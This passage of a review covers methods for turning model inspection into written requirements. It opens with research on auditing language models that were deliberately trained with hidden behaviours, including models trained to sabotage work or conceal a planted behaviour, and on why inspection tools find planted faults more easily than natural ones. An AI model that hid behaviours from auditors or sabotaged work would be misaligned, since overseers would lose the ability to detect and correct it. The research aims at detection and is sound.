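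The investigators also knew there was something to find, and they were not penalised if nine of their ten guesses were wrong. A company that acted on all ten would waste a great deal of effort. One remedy is to include models with nothing planted in them. Anthropic did this in a blind game with five models, three trained to sabotage its work and two ordinary, so an auditor could also fail by wrongly flagging an ordinary model.

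Another problem is that investigators got no credit for finding a real fault that nobody had planted, which is what an audit for unwritten requirements is meant to find. AuditBench's models had such a fault. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model read 11,060 records of investigations and look for unexpected behaviour. In about a fifth of them, the model under investigation finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11% of the examples for the affected models had a user's message in place of an answer. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst one fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the rest were false alarms.

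The figures were revised because the models did not stop at the end of their answers. Researchers found this fault by reading outputs and used inspection only in later checks. Everyone already wanted a model to stop when its answer was finished, so finding the fault was debugging rather than discovering a requirement. The case also shows that careful researchers can publish results from models without noticing an obvious fault in them.

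### Planted and natural behaviour

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy for inspection tools to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three of these tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. To find such behaviour, they had a language model read answers to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and pick out anything unexpected. An agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

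The researchers then gave another model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and plain-language translations of activations did not improve its predictions, and the result was the same for models from three companies. The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. That link appeared in the plain-language translations for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

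Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour stands out because it brings in a concept unrelated to the conversation. Features about AI regulation, for instance, are suspicious when the prompt has nothing to do with it. A natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt, so the tools' output looks normal. For example, a description of the repairs model's activations might mention fluent writing, but the tenant's message is fluently written, so a reader would see an accurate description of the message and no sign of a fault.

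The experiment is still an imperfect test of elicitation, because it measured whether tools could explain behaviour that someone had already noticed, not whether they could draw attention to it. The researchers also barred the predicting model from intervening on activations, which would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Running that experiment is often better anyway, since a full investigation by editing prompts cost only $1 to $2.

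Other results suggest that recently planted behaviour is easier to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that the changes from this kind of training are concentrated in a small part of the difference between the new weights and the old ones, which makes them easier to isolate. Isolating them this way requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which doesn't exist if the model was trained on faulty records from the start. Shenoy and colleagues found something similar with their add-on. When they planted two behaviours after training the add-on, the model described them in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the model they built the add-on from already had the behaviours, the rates fell to 8% and 10%.

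On the other hand, the experimenters trained AuditBench's models to conceal the planted behaviour. The repairs model had no such training, so a tester who thought to vary the spelling would see the difference at once. Planted behaviour may therefore be harder to find through behavioural testing than most natural faults.

The way experimenters plant a behaviour can also affect the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in medical models: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients and giving low doses to Asian patients. They audited 163 models that had learned one of these biases through different kinds of training. Three tools that used activations all helped to find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find.

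Even for a single bias, the results varied with the side effects of training. Among models with the racial bias, a tool that reads activations found more relevant words in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it found fewer in those that had kept more of their general conversational ability (−0.40). Wang and colleagues warn that these are only correlations. They also cite Szablewski and colleagues, who had found that results from planted behaviour depend strongly and unpredictably on the training method.

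## Methods for turning what inspection shows into written requirements

Inspecting a model gives people something to object to, but people still have to raise the objections and write them down as requirements. Several groups have built this process into their methods. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, start from the observation that experts "often cannot fully articulate the constraints their problem requires". An expert notices a flaw in a model and asks for a change, so a data scientist trains another model, which has a different flaw. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck, because each objection requires setting up and solving a new optimisation problem.

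### Editing within the set of good models

Zhong and colleagues' solution is to compute the good models first and let the expert choose among them. They use additive models in which each curve is a staircase, so a model is just a list of weights ω that give the height of each step. Inside the Rashomon set they fit an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as there are weights:

(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

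Here ω_c is the model at the centre, and the matrix Q determines how far the weights can move before the loss gets too high. In most of the experiments, the limit on the loss is 1% above the lowest loss. The researchers make the ellipsoid as large as they can while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set.

If an expert wants a curve that never falls, the software adds the condition ωₖ ≤ ωₖ₊₁ for each pair of neighbouring steps. Among the models that satisfy these conditions, it then looks for the one that makes the left side of the formula smallest. If that smallest value is at most 1, the edited model is nearly as accurate as the best one.

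In an invented example, a pneumonia model gives patients aged 87 to 99 a weight of 0.5 and patients over 100 a weight of 0.2. A doctor objects that risk should never fall with age. With the other weights held fixed, suppose the ellipsoid is

400(ω₁ − 0.5)² + 4(ω₂ − 0.2)² ≤ 1

The second coefficient is small because the data include few patients over 100, so changing their weight barely affects the loss. The best model that satisfies the doctor's rule sets both weights to about 0.497, which gives a value of 0.36, or roughly 36% of the extra loss allowed. If the data included many more patients over 100, the second coefficient might be 100, and the best possible value would be 7.2. No good model would then satisfy the rule, and the doctor would have to decide whether the rule was wrong or the records were misleading.

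Zhong and colleagues tried such edits on public datasets. In data on 768 people tested for diabetes, the predicted risk dropped suddenly at a body mass index of 40. Fitting the ellipsoid took about 13 seconds, and finding a good model without the drop took less than a thousandth of a second. For data on 24,508 intensive-care patients, fitting it took six to seven minutes. Models sampled from the diabetes ellipsoid had an average accuracy of 76.0%, the same as the best model. For a dataset on reoffending, the sampled models averaged 68.3%, compared with 69.6% for the best model.

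The researchers made up the requests themselves, and no experts took part. The experiments show that edits can be quick and reduce accuracy only slightly, but they don't show that experts would ask for sensible edits.

The method also has a serious limitation when the labels are at fault. If someone draws a curve outside the ellipsoid, the software returns the closest good model, which may keep part of what the person objected to. For the housing association, the software could put back some of the preference for fluent writers, because a fair model's predictions would differ from the staff's labels.

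### Doctors redraw the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets people redraw a curve however they like. It shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patients the edit affects, and it saves the edit with a message in which the user can explain the reason.

Two doctors on the research team used the software to examine medical models. In a pneumonia model, the predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to the level of patients about 30 years younger. The doctors feared that very old patients would miss care they needed, so the team held the predicted risk constant after age 100. The edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. Among the 28 patients in the sample whom it affected, the model wrongly predicted two more deaths than before. The software also showed that these patients were disproportionately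 women.

This edit could become a written requirement that, of two patients who differ only in age, the older one must not get the lower predicted risk. A tester can check this by raising the age in real records, changing nothing else, and confirming that the predicted risk never falls. Checking the age curve alone is not enough, because the model also has terms for pairs of features, and one involving age could still lower the risk. GAM Changer saves the edited curve and the message, but its users have to write the rule and the test themselves.

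The doctors' reasons were sometimes more informative than the edits. A model trained on data from 26,564 children predicted which of them needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures, where many readings were probably errors. One doctor raised the risk there anyway, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. That reason comes close to an unwritten requirement that the model err towards treatment when a reading looks faulty. Inspection revealed it, and the team adopted it in the edited model. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt this model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there. The doctors were co-authors of the paper, so other doctors might find the tool less useful.

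### Asking for a judgement first

People who see a curve may just think of a reason why it makes sense. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by asking 15 clinicians for their judgement first. A model of deaths in intensive care had produced 126 if-then rules. For each rule, the clinicians saw a summary of the patients it covered and rated those patients' risk of dying against the average, without seeing how many had died. The researchers then looked for the rules where the ratings and the death rates disagreed most.

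Some of the disagreements exposed faults in the data. Staff can't fully test the responsiveness of patients on a breathing tube, and the dataset gave these patients the lowest possible score, which normally indicates a deep coma. A measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Most patients without a measurement were not on a breathing tube, so the model was partly using the oxygen measure to detect who was on one.

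Zhong and colleagues found a sudden dip near that average in a model trained on the same data. The dip appeared in 7,012 of the 10,000 good models they sampled, and some of the others had an upward jump at the same place. Their software can smooth the curve, but the filled-in values stay in the data. A team that recorded only "remove the dip" would miss the more useful requirement, which is to handle missing measurements separately.

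Clinicians made mistakes too. They underestimated the danger of some abnormal blood results and overestimated the risk to patients over 80 who were otherwise in reasonable condition, so a doctor's rule about age needs checking as well. Removing the rules with the most disagreement made predictions worse on data like the training data but better on patients from later years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made predictions on the later patients worse again.

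Later studies found modest gains. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025), 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists judged 46 rules about when a child can come off a ventilator. Dropping the three most disputed rules raised the AUC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, a difference the researchers consider unlikely to matter clinically. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 389 rules for an intensive-care warning system. The final system used 180 rules, and its F1 score in testing rose from 0.52 to 0.56, though the team also retrained the system after the review.

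These studies measured predictions and did not count new requirements. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* is closer to elicitation because it uses learned rules to suggest ideas an expert might not have thought of. Its premise is that people struggle to write precise rules but can often spot a bad one.

### Editing preferences in words

For models without curves to edit, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people edit statements about what they seem to want. A language model first suggests reasons for choosing one option over another, then condenses them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The software links each dimension to a direction in the embeddings of the options.

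Each participant made 20 choices. After each one, some participants saw three statements about what the choice implied. One group could keep or delete each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The software then chose the person's weights θ to minimise

choice loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The choice loss measures how badly the weights predict the person's choices, and λ penalizes large weights. The weights θ̄ come from the person's edits, and μ sets how much the edits count.

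| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas (450 people) | Films (449 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding keep-or-delete edits | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding five-level edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The figures are changes, in percentage points, in how often the software correctly predicted choices it had not learned from. Edits helped most when the software had seen few choices. But with keep-or-delete edits for films, people clearly preferred the edited summaries even though predictions did not improve. So someone's approval of a description is weak evidence that it is accurate.

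Unlike the researchers who reversed votes in preference data, Wojtowicz and colleagues let the people who made the choices correct the conclusions drawn from those choices. However, participants could not add a dimension that the language model had missed, so a preference outside the model's ten would not have been written down.

### Starting from failures or causes

Requirements engineers have proposed two other starting points. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) starts with failures. Software generates situations in a simulator until the system violates a requirement, and engineers describe the condition responsible, called an obstacle. They can then change the system, make the requirement more precise or correct their assumptions about the environment.

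In one example, a car that brakes for pedestrians kept failing to detect children because a child looks small to the camera. In the scenarios that had caused collisions, training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians reduced the collision rate from 100% to zero in normal weather. When the car instead braked gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, it hit a child in 2 of 25 runs. The team also wrote down limits on visibility and thresholds for confidence and reaction time.

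Everyone already wanted the car to stop for children, so this was mostly a matter of meeting an existing requirement. But an earlier fix had made the car brake unnecessarily more often, and a limit on how much unnecessary braking passengers should tolerate may well have been an unwritten requirement. No stakeholders took part, and Bennaceur and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary process.

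*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements from a diagram of causes and effects. In three workshops, two Siemens engineers and two researchers drew one for an electric motor whose cooling system can fail. A broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate and can also reduce cooling, but not every vibrating motor overheats. This led to a written requirement that the training data include vibration without a cooling fault, and another that the model never diagnose a fault from vibration alone.

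The diagram also implied that vibration should be unrelated to room temperature, so a monitor could raise an alarm if the two started to rise and fall together. Heyn and colleagues call their paper a vision and did not measure whether the requirements improved the model. They also have no test for whether a diagram includes enough causes. The housing association could have drawn a similar diagram of how staff assign labels, but it would have included fluent writing only if somebody had thought of that.

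### A procedure in seven steps

Nobody has tested a complete process that starts with inspecting a model and ends with a requirement that the next model also meets. The procedure below combines parts of these studies and uses the housing association as its example.

1. Ask tenants and repairs officers what should make a request urgent before they see any model. Gennatas and colleagues' results support asking first, and Sharifi Noorian and colleagues' "should-know" lists give some further support.

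2. Inspect several models that meet the brief, trained with different seeds or methods. There is strong evidence that such models differ. That comparing them reveals more requirements is an inference.

3. Describe the differences through their consequences, such as two messages about the same leak and how long each tenant would wait. This is an inference from experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked the question.

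4. Ask the people affected whether they accept each difference. The trials with clinicians show that experts can raise useful objections. That tenants could do the same is an inference.

5. Record the reason for each decision, who gave it and who disagreed. The GAM Changer trials show that people can do this as they work. That it prevents later mistakes is an inference.

6. Write a rule and a test. The rule might be "same leak, same wait", and the test could use 200 real messages, each in a fluent and a misspelt version. Zhong and colleagues show that some objections translate into exact constraints, and Heyn and colleagues show how to derive tests. No study here measured whether such tests protect anyone.

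7. Run the test on every retrained model and inspect the model again. Yang and colleagues' finding that updates can break unstated requirements supports repeating the test. Repeating the inspection is an inference from the fact that a new model may fill a gap in the specification differently.

### Cost and who gets asked

People's time is likely to cost more than computing. In the study by Gennatas and colleagues, 15 clinicians each judged 126 rules in an average of 41 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per rule, for a total of about ten hours. At that speed, one person would need over 170 hours to judge the 32,000 features in one of the reward model's sparse autoencoders. For large models, software has to shorten the list first, and it may drop a feature that someone would have objected to.

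In the studies where people judged a model's rules or edited its curves, the participants were clinicians and data scientists. The experiments on editing preferences in words recruited members of the public, but only to correct statements about their own preferences. The GAM Changer team planned to involve people affected by edited models, but its published trials include no patients or borrowers. With software that shows whom an edit affects, the association could invite tenants whose ranking would change. It may need to visit or phone them, because a written survey would probably miss many of the tenants who send short, misspelt messages.

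### When stakeholders disagree

Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to applicants whose debts were below 3% of their income. Five thought this made sense, because such people have little experience of borrowing, but two of those five raised the scores anyway. One said that other inputs already covered experience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third wanted to ask finance experts first, and a fourth kept the pattern. The researchers had suggested this edit, so the trial doesn't show how many would have objected unprompted.

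The two people who raised the scores made the same edit for different reasons, which could later lead to different decisions. If the lender stopped recording borrowing experience, the first reason would no longer apply but the second would. This is a good argument for storing reasons along with rules.

Digitale and colleagues gave the experts' judgement less weight when the experts disagreed. Doctors, nurses and therapists did give somewhat different answers. This weighting is reasonable for a factual question, such as whether a child will be able to breathe unaided, although experts can agree and still be wrong. It would be a poor way to settle what people want, because whenever people disagreed, the result would tend to follow the model's existing behaviour.

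It therefore helps to settle the factual part of a dispute first. If repairs officers say that tenants who keep ringing have worse leaks, the association can compare the number of calls with what plumbers found. Even if the officers are right, the association still has to decide how long a tenant who has a bad leak but rings only once should wait. Whoever decides should record the objections, so that tenants can challenge the decision when the model is next retrained.
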